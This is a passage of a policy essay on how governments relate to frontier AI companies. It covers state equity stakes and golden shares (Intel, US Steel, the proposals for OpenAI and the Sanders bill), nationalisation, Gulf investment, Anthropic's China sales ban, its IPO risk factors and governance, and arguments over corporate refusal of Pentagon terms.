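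Another reform has made it easier for British savers to buy into companies that list elsewhere. Since January 2026 a foreign company can sell shares to the British public through an approved platform without preparing a separate British prospectus. *Anthropic向英国个人投资者配售渠道曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that SpaceX sold $364 million of shares this way in June. Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* reports that Anthropic then appointed a British platform, RetailBook, for its own offer. British savers may profit from these offers, but their money helps to finance American companies, and their small holdings give Britain no control over them.

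Neither of the reported proposals would have moved Anthropic's headquarters, so London would have gained researchers and sales staff while senior executives kept making decisions in San Francisco. European start-ups that leave often end up with a similar split. The European Investment Bank found that most of them move their legal headquarters or top management abroad and keep research and engineering in the EU. Weik and colleagues found that most staff end up abroad. Both findings can be true if the team at home stays the same size while new hires join the American office.

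Britain can compete for research offices because it has the researchers, but using capital to attract a frontier company's headquarters would be much harder. According to the Sovereign AI Fund, Britain's AI start-ups raised a total of $7.9 billion in venture capital in 2025. Anthropic raised about ten times that in a single offering in New York.

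## Should the state own part of its leading AI companies?

Britain buys small stakes in young AI companies through its sovereign fund. In 2026 Americans debated whether much larger companies should give the public some of their shares for free. President Trump liked the idea, OpenAI reportedly offered 5 per cent of itself, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law to take half of every big AI company. Critics called all of this nationalisation, although most of it would leave the state with very little control.

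### What each kind of ownership lets a state do

A state with a passive minority stake owns some of the shares but has no independent say in running the company. It gains if the shares rise or pay dividends. If it can use its votes freely, it can take part in the few decisions that go to shareholders, such as a merger, and it may also get a seat on the board. A golden share carries special rights, usually vetoes over listed decisions, and may have no financial value. When a state nationalises a company, it takes control of the whole company and normally has to pay the owners.

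| Form of ownership | Sale of the company | Move abroad | Military use | Model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | No say | No say | No say | No say |
| Stake with votes or a board seat | A vote, and a veto only if the stake is large | A vote on moving the legal seat, rarely on moving staff | A director learns of contracts and has one vote | A director may learn of plans and has one vote |
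| Golden share | Veto, if the terms include one | Veto, if the terms include one | Only if the terms mention it | Only if the terms mention it |
| Nationalisation | The state decides | The state decides | The state decides | The state decides |

Shareholders rarely vote on what a company sells or to whom. A government that wanted to use its shares to delay a model or secure a military contract would have to work through the board, and directors owe their duty to the company, even if a minister chose them. In June, export law gave the US government much more power over Anthropic's models than a board seat would have.

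### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of Intel, a chip maker in financial trouble, for $8.9 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains that the government didn't need a new appropriation from Congress because much of the money was left over from grants under the CHIPS Act, a Biden-era law. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that such money had often been meant to be given without the government taking a stake in return.

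The government has no seat on Intel's board and, with limited exceptions, must vote as the board recommends. It also holds a warrant to buy roughly another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-making business falls below 51 per cent. The other shareholders would then own a smaller share of Intel, so they have a reason to oppose selling the business.

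So far the stake has mainly made money. Intel's shares had risen fourfold by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). At that price, the government's holding would be worth more than $35 billion on paper. There is no public sign that officials have used their votes to overrule Intel's managers, and the agreement gives them little power to do so.

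US Steel gave the government a golden share, free of charge, in June 2025 to win approval for its sale to Nippon Steel. The share pays no dividend, but US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, register abroad, shift production or jobs out of the country, or cut the investment Nippon promised. The president also chooses one of the directors.

Officials used this golden share within about three months. In September 2025 US Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there but keep paying about 800 of them. According to the Wall Street Journal, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the chief executive that Trump would use the veto, and the company reversed its decision. The golden share therefore did more to keep work in one place than $8.9 billion of Intel shares could have. But officials used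 it against an ordinary business decision with no obvious connection to national security. A minister with a similar share in an AI company might use it to save an office in a marginal constituency.

### OpenAI's 5 per cent

White House officials had been discussing a public stake with Sam Altman for more than a year when Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June 2026. He described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). In April OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies using AI, and might pay its returns to households. Trump's advisers had not agreed on a design. Two cabinet members had discussed different ideas before the export controls on Anthropic disrupted the industry, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure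 of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026).

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government a 5 per cent stake. The report came only a week after the government had persuaded the company to hold back GPT-5.6. That timing is weak evidence that the offer was meant to win goodwill, because OpenAI had first raised the idea long before the delay.

At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, 5 per cent was worth $42.6 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. In November investors put in $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The same 5 per cent is now worth

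0.05 × $1.25 trillion = $62.5 billion,

or about $180 for each American. If a fund paid out a twentieth of that every year, each person would get about $9. Even the $1.25 trillion is a little uncertain, because OpenAI was still looking for the rest of a $20 billion round on 2 December, according to Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*.

Ordinary shares would give the government 5 per cent of the votes, but it could not choose any directors, because the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, appoints the board. Microsoft held about 27 per cent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and it could not choose a director either.

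OpenAI wants the other leading AI companies to give up a similar share. This is reasonable from its point of view, since giving away 5 per cent alone would leave its investors worse off than its competitors' investors. But the same percentage would cost some companies more than others. Alphabet, Google's parent, is worth about $4.4 trillion, so its 5 per cent would come to $220 billion, and much of that value comes from search advertising and YouTube. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of joining, and the offer costs OpenAI nothing as long as they stay out.

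Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was not in talks about giving equity to the government. The company supports wider ownership of AI in principle. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a paper in which Anthropic argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before the gains arrive instead of taxing and redistributing the gains afterwards. Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Such a fund would not require Anthropic to give the government equity, because the fund could buy shares on the stock exchange, as anyone can now that the company is listed.

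By early December neither the White House nor any leading AI company had announced a transfer of shares. Lawyers would still have to work out how a company can give shares to the government, and the plan may need an act of Congress. Congress would also have to decide how to spend any income that went into the general Treasury. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and after that its directors would have to justify a gift of this size to many more shareholders.

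### Sanders's 50 per cent

Sanders first described his plan in early June. Altman then approached him privately, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), but they remained far apart. The bill Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. It covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services, so it would probably reach Nvidia and the big cloud companies. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, points out that the companies couldn't pay with existing shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the public half, which would halve every existing owner's percentage.

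According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. Their job would be to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's solvency. With exactly half the votes, they could block anything that needs a majority, but they would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything.

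The bill would also give companies 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. This addresses Google's likely objection to giving up a share of YouTube, but it is hardly practical, because Google has built Gemini into its search engine and office software and it would be difficult to say where the AI business ends. Half of DeepMind would presumably go to the American fund too, with nothing for the British public.

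Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that an annual payment of 5 per cent of the fund, or $350 billion, could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but most of the companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to raise much of the money by selling shares. If it sold a twentieth of its holding each year, its 50 per cent stake would fall to about 30 per cent after ten years. The public therefore probably could not receive the full payments and also keep its veto. The $7 trillion figure also depends on investors valuing the companies as highly after the state had taken half of them.

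The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026). Trump's and Sanders's proposals differ greatly on control, although the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* treats them as the same basic idea. A voluntary gift of 5 per cent would not give the state a director, whereas Sanders's plan would give it a veto. Free-market critics are more persuasive about where small stakes may lead. The Trump administration already holds interests in roughly 20 private companies, by the Cato Institute's count (cited in Fortune, 2026).

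### Do shares spread the gains?

The government already takes a share of these companies' profits through tax. From every $100 of profit made in the United States, a company owes $21 in federal corporate tax, which leaves $79. A 5 per cent shareholder has a claim to just under $4 of that. Congress could collect about the same amount, without the government owning any shares, by raising the tax rate from 21 to 25 per cent.

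Shares have an advantage over tax because they can gain value long before the company makes a profit. OpenAI's internal documents projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to Fortune. The article presents these losses as a warning to taxpayers about becoming shareholders, but they are also a reason to prefer shares, because a tax on profits would raise nothing from OpenAI for years. A company also can't deprive the state of its share of any rise in value by booking profits in Ireland.

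The government could not lose money on shares it got for free unless it later felt obliged to rescue the company. It would be tempted to do so if millions of household accounts held the shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already written to the White House in November 2025 to demand assurances that taxpayers would not bail out AI companies.

Norway's oil fund, which supporters often cite as a model, makes the country less dependent on oil by using oil money to buy shares in thousands of other companies (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). An American fund that held only AI shares would make the country more dependent on AI. If AI companies crashed, their tax payments, the stock market and the public's fund would fall together. A fund could gradually sell its AI shares and buy other things, as Norway does, but it would then lose whatever influence the shares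 had brought.

### Do shares keep a company at home?

A 5 per cent stake would do almost nothing to stop OpenAI from leaving. The company also has little reason to leave, and American tax law already discourages companies from moving abroad only on paper. A company that moves its legal seat abroad still counts as American for tax if its old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new company. Sanders's bill would lower that threshold to more than half for large AI companies, but founders could still move their companies before they reached $200 million in sales.

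The question matters more to Britain, which has lost companies to American buyers. In a British company, a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can block changes to the constitution and one common form of takeover. Fractile is valued at £5 billion, so a quarter of it would cost £1.25 billion, two and a half times what the sovereign fund started with. A golden share would be far cheaper. Britain has held golden shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce since it privatised them in the 1980s. They limit any single foreign shareholder to 15 per cent, and BAE's chief executive must be British. But the state could set those terms because it owned the companies before it sold them, whereas a start-up's founders would have to agree to a veto that made their shares harder to sell.

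A golden share in DeepMind might not have prevented much of what happened to the company. Ministers could have used it to block the sale, if they had been willing to. A veto over moving the headquarters would not have stopped Google from giving the top job to somebody in California. Contract terms are easier to write for a steel plant than for an AI company. For an AI company, they would have to cover where senior managers work and who controls the model weights, and the company could find ways around most wordings.

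Members of the European Union have less freedom to use golden shares, because the EU's highest court treats them as barriers to investment. In 2003 it struck down the golden share that Britain, then a member, held in the airport operator BAA. But a year earlier it had allowed Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies, which protected energy supplies and had clear limits. France could probably defend a narrow veto over Mistral's defence work more easily than a general ban on selling the company.

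### When the regulator owns shares

Axios observed that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the company's models. The direct effect on the budget would be small. If a delay took 2 per cent, or $25 billion, off OpenAI's value, a 5 per cent government stake would lose $1.25 billion, while the US government spends about $7 trillion a year. The government also expects tax from successful AI companies whether or not it owns shares.

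Voters might create a stronger conflict. Altman has mentioned Trump accounts, which are investment accounts that parents open for their children, as a possible place to hold the shares. An official who held back a dangerous model would then reduce the savings of millions of families, sometimes just before an election. Zuckerman warns that a fund could protect AI companies from regulation and competition. OpenAI's condition would stop the government from favouring one large company over another, but the government would still gain if all the large companies did well at the expense of a new competitor.

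The government's roles as shareholder and regulator can easily overlap, as they did with Intel. In September 2025, weeks after the government took its stake, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. The Federal Trade Commission cleared the investment that December. There is no evidence that the stake influenced the decision, but one part of the government was reviewing a deal that could make money for another.

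Foreign customers may also object. When the US government bought shares in Intel, the company warned investors that this could harm its business abroad, which brought in about three quarters of its revenue. Quartz calls this the Huawei problem in reverse, after the Chinese company that the United States treated as too close to the Chinese government to trust. Even a tiny stake can cause suspicion. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and got one of its three board seats, and American politicians cited this for years as evidence against TikTok. Since June 2026, though, OpenAI's foreign customers have known that the US government can cut them off without owning any of the company.

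Putting the shares in an independent fund with no voting rights would reduce the conflict of interest. It would also remove any control the government hoped to gain, so ministers would have to choose between the money and the influence.

### Nationalisation and a single national project

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made the most direct recent argument for nationalisation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argued that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profit. The condition in the title has not been met, since Anthropic had a record stock market listing three months later. Buying OpenAI alone at its latest valuation would cost $1.25 trillion, more than a year of American defence spending. A president could not simply seize the company, because the Supreme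 Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no power to take over the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

Under other proposals, the state would lead the country's main AI effort without necessarily buying the companies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a system from Chinese spies and that a weapon this powerful needed a proper chain of command. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. It wanted to fund leading AI and cloud companies through long contracts, which would have left them privately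 owned.

A single project would have one set of weights to guard and could pool chips that rival companies now use separately. It could also spend longer on safety testing without losing customers to a competitor. The idea can therefore appeal both to people who want to beat China and to people who want more time for testing, but they would want the project to run at different speeds.

The security argument is weaker than it sounds. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, leaked the bomb's design from the original Manhattan Project despite its great secrecy. A public race might also provoke rivals. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice an AI Manhattan Project and might sabotage it before it finished.

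A state project would probably also lose foreigners who could not get clearance and some researchers who did not want to work only for the military. The Manhattan Project did employ foreigners (Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor), but no rival company was offering them shares. Progress might slow too, because private investors would stop paying for computing power if they could not own the result.

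Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, compared having one Western AGI project with having several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found the effects on security and on the race with China uncertain, and opposed a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Events in 2026 support that concern. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms and then sue because it was a separate company with other customers. The Pentagon was able to replace it because OpenAI and Google were separate companies too. In a single project, an employee who objected to an order would have no other frontier laboratory in the country to join, and officials would have no second model to check the first against.

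Washington may get much of this power over AI companies without owning them. An analyst quoted in *What AI nationalization could really look like* expects "soft nationalization", in which officials steer private companies, because it is easier and cheaper than taking them over. In 2026 the government delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI without owning a share in either company.

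## Where do founders' interests and the national interest part, and who should decide?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. It also refuses to sell Claude to Chinese-owned companies, though American law would let it serve most of them. The first refusal angered the US government and the second suited it, but the same few people made both decisions. A state that relies on private companies therefore depends partly on what their founders want.

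### What founders want

Most founders want money, and a growing company also brings its home country jobs and tax. The two interests diverge when a foreign buyer appears, because foreign money is worth as much to the founder as domestic money. But money explains less of founders' behaviour in AI than in most industries. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

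Founders who need computing power are drawn to whoever has chips, electricity and cash. DeepMind's founders went to Google for it, and more recently American companies have gone to the Gulf. Scientific ambition has a similar effect, since a researcher with a hard problem may not care much which country supplies the machines. Researchers also like to publish, which helps a government attract talent but makes it harder to keep a code-breaking method secret.

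Anthropic's two refusals show that ethical limits can help or hinder the state. A founder's wish for personal control can do the same. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but has 61 per cent of the votes, according to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026). No foreign buyer can take over Meta without his agreement, but a founder with that much control can also turn down a government. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

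Governments can offer money and computing power fairly easily, but they have much less to offer a founder who cares most about ethics or control. This helps to explain why a $200 million contract did not change Anthropic's position.

### The nation and the government of the day

Officials usually describe what they want as the national interest, but their view of that interest changes. The Biden administration's export rule on model weights would also have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including the Gulf states, could buy. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced the end of that rule and, in the same week, agreed to large chip sales to the Gulf. Both administrations said they were protecting America's lead in AI.

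Officials may have private interests too. Also in May 2025, MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, was paying for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from a company part-owned by Trump's family. There is no public proof that this influenced the chip agreement, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest.

A rough test of whether a demand serves the national interest is whether it would survive a change of government. The demand for "any lawful use" might, because most defence secretaries would prefer a model with fewer restrictions. The ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic probably would not, because the government could have met any military need by changing supplier. The test is imperfect because voters sometimes elect a government to change policy, and a company that dismissed every new policy as temporary would be ignoring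 their choice.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave. The threat of exit can make a complaint more effective, but if the strongest critics leave early, nobody is left to press for change. This happened to some extent when Google left Project Maven in 2018 and the Pentagon continued with suppliers that had fewer qualms about the work.

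An AI company can exit by refusing a contract or by moving abroad. An American frontier company can easily refuse a contract, but it would struggle to move because export law covers much of its technology and it could not take its data centres. A British start-up can do both. Hirschman (1978) argued in *Exit, Voice, and the State* that a small state can discourage people from leaving by providing public goods they would miss. Britain makes a modest attempt at this by offering free supercomputer time.

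*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game between a citizen and a state. The state gives way only if the citizen can credibly leave and the state depends on the citizen staying. Anthropic seemed to meet both conditions in February, because it hardly needed the Pentagon's money and the Pentagon's classified systems relied on Claude. Hegseth tried to make leaving far more damaging for Anthropic instead of giving way, and the Pentagon reduced its dependence on the company by signing with OpenAI the same day.

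Hirschman first assumed that complaining was a burden and that leaving usually was not. He later wrote that the American protests of 1970 changed his mind by reminding him that speaking out is not always a burden. Anthropic's public refusal also brought it some benefits. Downloads of Claude rose, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that most of the company's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. But the June export order took a main product off the market just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

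### Does the bargain wear out?

Raymond Vernon, another economist, explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why a company's power over a foreign government may not last. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so governments offer it low taxes and other favours. Once it has dug the mine and built a railway, it can't move them. The government can then raise the taxes or seize the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. In 1971, Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott.

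Vernon's theory needs some adjustment for AI, because he wrote about foreign investors and the most powerful government dealing with AI companies is their own. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) treats the relationship between company and government as a series of negotiations over particular policies, in which the company does not necessarily keep losing bargaining power.

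Data centres look most like Vernon's mines. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of American data centres, starting in Texas and New York. Once they were finished, a state could raise taxes on the buildings or restrict their electricity. But AI chips become outdated within several years, while a copper mine lasts for decades. The company must then decide where to put the replacements, so a government that taxed or restricted it too heavily would lose that investment. The company can also copy its model weights to other machines, if export law allows it.

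Security clearances also tie a company to its home country, though less strongly. Only the government can grant them, and a company that has spent years getting its staff cleared can't use the clearances in another country. For now they matter mainly for classified work, which brings in little of a frontier company's income. They would matter far more if the NSA carried out its reported plan to require them for sensitive cryptography research, because officials could then decide who does some of the company's ordinary science.

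A stock market listing makes a government's threats more damaging to a company, though it doesn't stop the company from moving. An official who posts a threat can wipe billions off its value within hours. But Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion without needing a minister's approval, and it gave many American savers a reason to dislike attacks on the company. Vernon's theory predicts that a company grows weaker after it commits itself. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed so far, and its listing is only weeks old.

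### Gulf money and Gulf data centres

The Gulf states have the money and energy that frontier companies most need. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers within a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The Emiratis also agreed to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

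OpenAI and the Trump administration argued that these countries would buy AI from somebody, and that American suppliers were better than Chinese ones. Critics worried that Chinese companies would get access to the chips, partly because G42 had once used Huawei equipment. G42 says it has removed the equipment and sold its Chinese investments. It would be hard to smuggle racks of computers out of a guarded site, but much easier to rent them to a Chinese customer through a front company. The American rule of November 2026 on renting computing power to Chinese companies now covers some of that risk.

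Putting data centres far from home also exposes them to attack. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An enemy of the host country can destroy a company's property, a different risk from the seizure by the host government that Vernon had in mind. The Emirati government has less reason to seize Stargate UAE than Chile had to seize its copper mines, because it would need new American chips within a few years.

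Anthropic took investment from Gulf states but tried to keep its computers out of the region. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of the Anthropic shares held by the bankrupt exchange FTX. By July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had decided to seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, according to a staff memo that Wired published. He guessed that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and told staff he was "not thrilled" about enriching authoritarian rulers. He still opposed building large training clusters there, because they would give such governments control of something the AI industry depends on. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September, and MGX joined its $30 billion round in February 2026.

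Amodei expected people to call this hypocritical. His distinction between investors and host countries is reasonable, because a country can switch off a data centre on its territory and a small shareholder without a board seat can't. But investors without votes still have influence if a company expects to need their money again. The record stock market listing probably did more to protect Anthropic from Gulf pressure than any limit in the investment contracts.

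### OpenAI's foreign partners

Stargate UAE was the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments get data centres and local versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI said it wanted to begin with ten projects and would coordinate with the US government. It later announced a 230-megawatt site in Norway and the Stargate project in north-east England. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI". That is a fair description of the Norwegian site but an odd one of a partnership with the UAE, which is an absolute monarchy.

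The main objection for partner countries is that hosting a data centre doesn't give them their own model. OpenAI keeps the weights, which may still be subject to American export law. The concern for the United States is that the programme gives OpenAI its own relationships with foreign governments, some of which may want things Washington doesn't. So far, OpenAI and the administration have mostly wanted the same things. OpenAI gets customers and electricity, and the administration gets countries that depend on American technology.

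When OpenAI withdrew from the north-east England project, it blamed conditions that it wanted Britain to change. Britain had little leverage because, in Vernon's terms, a company has the stronger bargaining position until it has built its project.

### The customers Anthropic turned away

Anthropic already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it widened the restriction. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operates. The change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

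The company cited security, because Chinese law can compel companies to share data and help the intelligence services, and competition, because a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore could use Claude to improve a rival model through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars. If that meant $250 million a year, it was about 5 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of roughly $5 billion. A cost that large suggests the company was not acting only to look patriotic.

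The ban still served Anthropic's commercial interests to some extent, because it excluded competitors that might have copied its models. It is also crude, since a company with 49 per cent Chinese ownership may be under more Chinese influence than one with 51 per cent, and an engineer at a Tencent-owned games studio in Europe loses a tool without having done anything wrong. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind soon afterwards, wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China made up about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving.

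No American law required the ban, so Anthropic was making foreign policy in a small way. Hardly anybody in Washington objected, though anyone who thinks a company should never set limits beyond what the law requires ought to object to the ban as well as to the limits in the Pentagon contract.

### What Anthropic told investors

An American company must describe its risks in a registration document called an S-1 before it sells shares to the public. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

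Anthropic told investors that Trump's February order and the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation might materially reduce its revenue, and that measures like the June export controls could happen again (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). Zhou (2026) writes in *The China Clause* that new controls might last longer or cover more models. Anthropic also admitted that its export compliance had not always worked and that it had voluntarily reported lapses to the authorities. This admission gives officials an ordinary legal reason to investigate a company they may already dislike.

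The most unusual warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing concern political retaliation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that the company listed investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff as possible forms. Anthropic still expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

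Lawyers write these sections to protect a company from lawsuits, so they include many things that will never happen. Visa decisions would be an oddly specific risk to invent, though, and foreign researchers who read the document might reasonably worry. Investors seem to have accepted the risk, since they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading (Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*).

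### Who can overrule the founders?

Company directors have to act in shareholders' interests, but American courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision. For instance, a board could defend turning down a $200 million contract as a way to protect the company's reputation.

Anthropic's directors have even more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue over that balance. Under Delaware law they normally need to own 2 per cent of the shares, which would cost $30 billion at Anthropic's valuation, but once a company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. Listing therefore makes it much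 cheaper for shareholders to sue, whether they want more caution or less.

Two special shares do more to settle who controls Anthropic:

- An independent trust of people with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board.
- A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Neither share carries any right to profits. The founders can block a sale to a foreign buyer, but they can't choose most of the board. Ordinary shareholders can do little except sell. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts may still call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI releases a better model first. A falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to pay staff and raise money, even if nobody could vote the founders out.

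A structure meant to protect founders from investors may not protect them from the state. Porcaro points out that the US government, which can take private property if it pays fair compensation, might try to take only the two special shares. Since they have no claim on profits, it could argue for a price far below the company's full value. A court might well disagree, because control of Anthropic is worth a great deal. The president would also probably need authority from Congress, and many engineers might resign. Porcaro thinks such a seizure is unlikely soon.

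A frontier company can't easily replace its staff, so they are often a stronger check on it than shareholders are. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over its Pentagon agreement. But staff pressure doesn't always favour caution. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

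Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). That makes it easier for them to resign on principle, though the 90 per cent they could not yet sell gives them a reason to stay quiet.

### The argument for deference

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). A more careful version of his argument runs as follows:

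1. Decisions about war and national security affect everyone in a country, so everyone should have a say in them.
2. Voters can remove a government, but they can't remove a chief executive.
3. A supplier that adds its own limits to the law takes part of the decision away from the people voters chose.
4. A company that sells to the military should therefore accept every lawful use, and campaign to change the law if it dislikes it.

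Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is true but incomplete, because voters can't punish a government for a secret programme they have never heard of. Defenders of deference can answer that congressional committees and courts see some of what the public doesn't. Foreigners whom the military attacks or watches have no vote, but they have no vote on a company's terms of service either.

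The third premise depends on whether the government can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about seven months, so Anthropic's limits were not a veto. Musk's refusal over Crimea was closer to one, because Ukraine had no comparable satellite service. If one AI company pulled far ahead of the rest, or if all of them adopted identical limits, the argument for deference would be much stronger.

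The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. American law generally lets a seller decline a customer, and elected politicians made that law too. When Congress wanted the government to be able to compel suppliers, it passed the Defense Production Act. A company would be defying democracy if it accepted the terms of a contract and then secretly weakened the model, but not if it openly declined the contract and obeyed any valid order that followed.

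### The argument for refusal

Amodei's main argument about surveillance was that the law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy personal data from brokers that they would often need a warrant to demand. Few officials had time to read all this data, but an AI model can process all of it. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in the law, but the Senate did not.

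One can fairly object that Congress may have left the gap on purpose and that nobody asked Anthropic to fill it. But a contract term is a modest way to fill it, since it binds only the customers who sign it and Congress can override it at any time. It also protects the public only weakly, because a rival can sell the same service without the limit.

Governments can also abuse powers that their own lawyers consider legal. The NSA secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls for years, until Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Telephone companies had handed over the records under secret court orders, and deferring to officials' reading of the law did nothing to expose the mistake. Companies can abuse power too, and a founder who controls a majority of shareholder votes faces fewer checks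 than most presidents. The risk of abuse by both is a good reason to limit the power of each, but not to transfer power from one to the other.

The simplest argument for refusal is that sellers may choose their terms. Chatham House notes that restrictions on how customers use a technology are extremely common. The usual reply is that an ordinary seller has many competitors, while only a handful of companies make frontier models. Governments have long required railways and telephone companies to serve everyone because they too had few competitors. But governments did this through published laws that applied to the whole industry, not by punishing one company after a failed negotiation.

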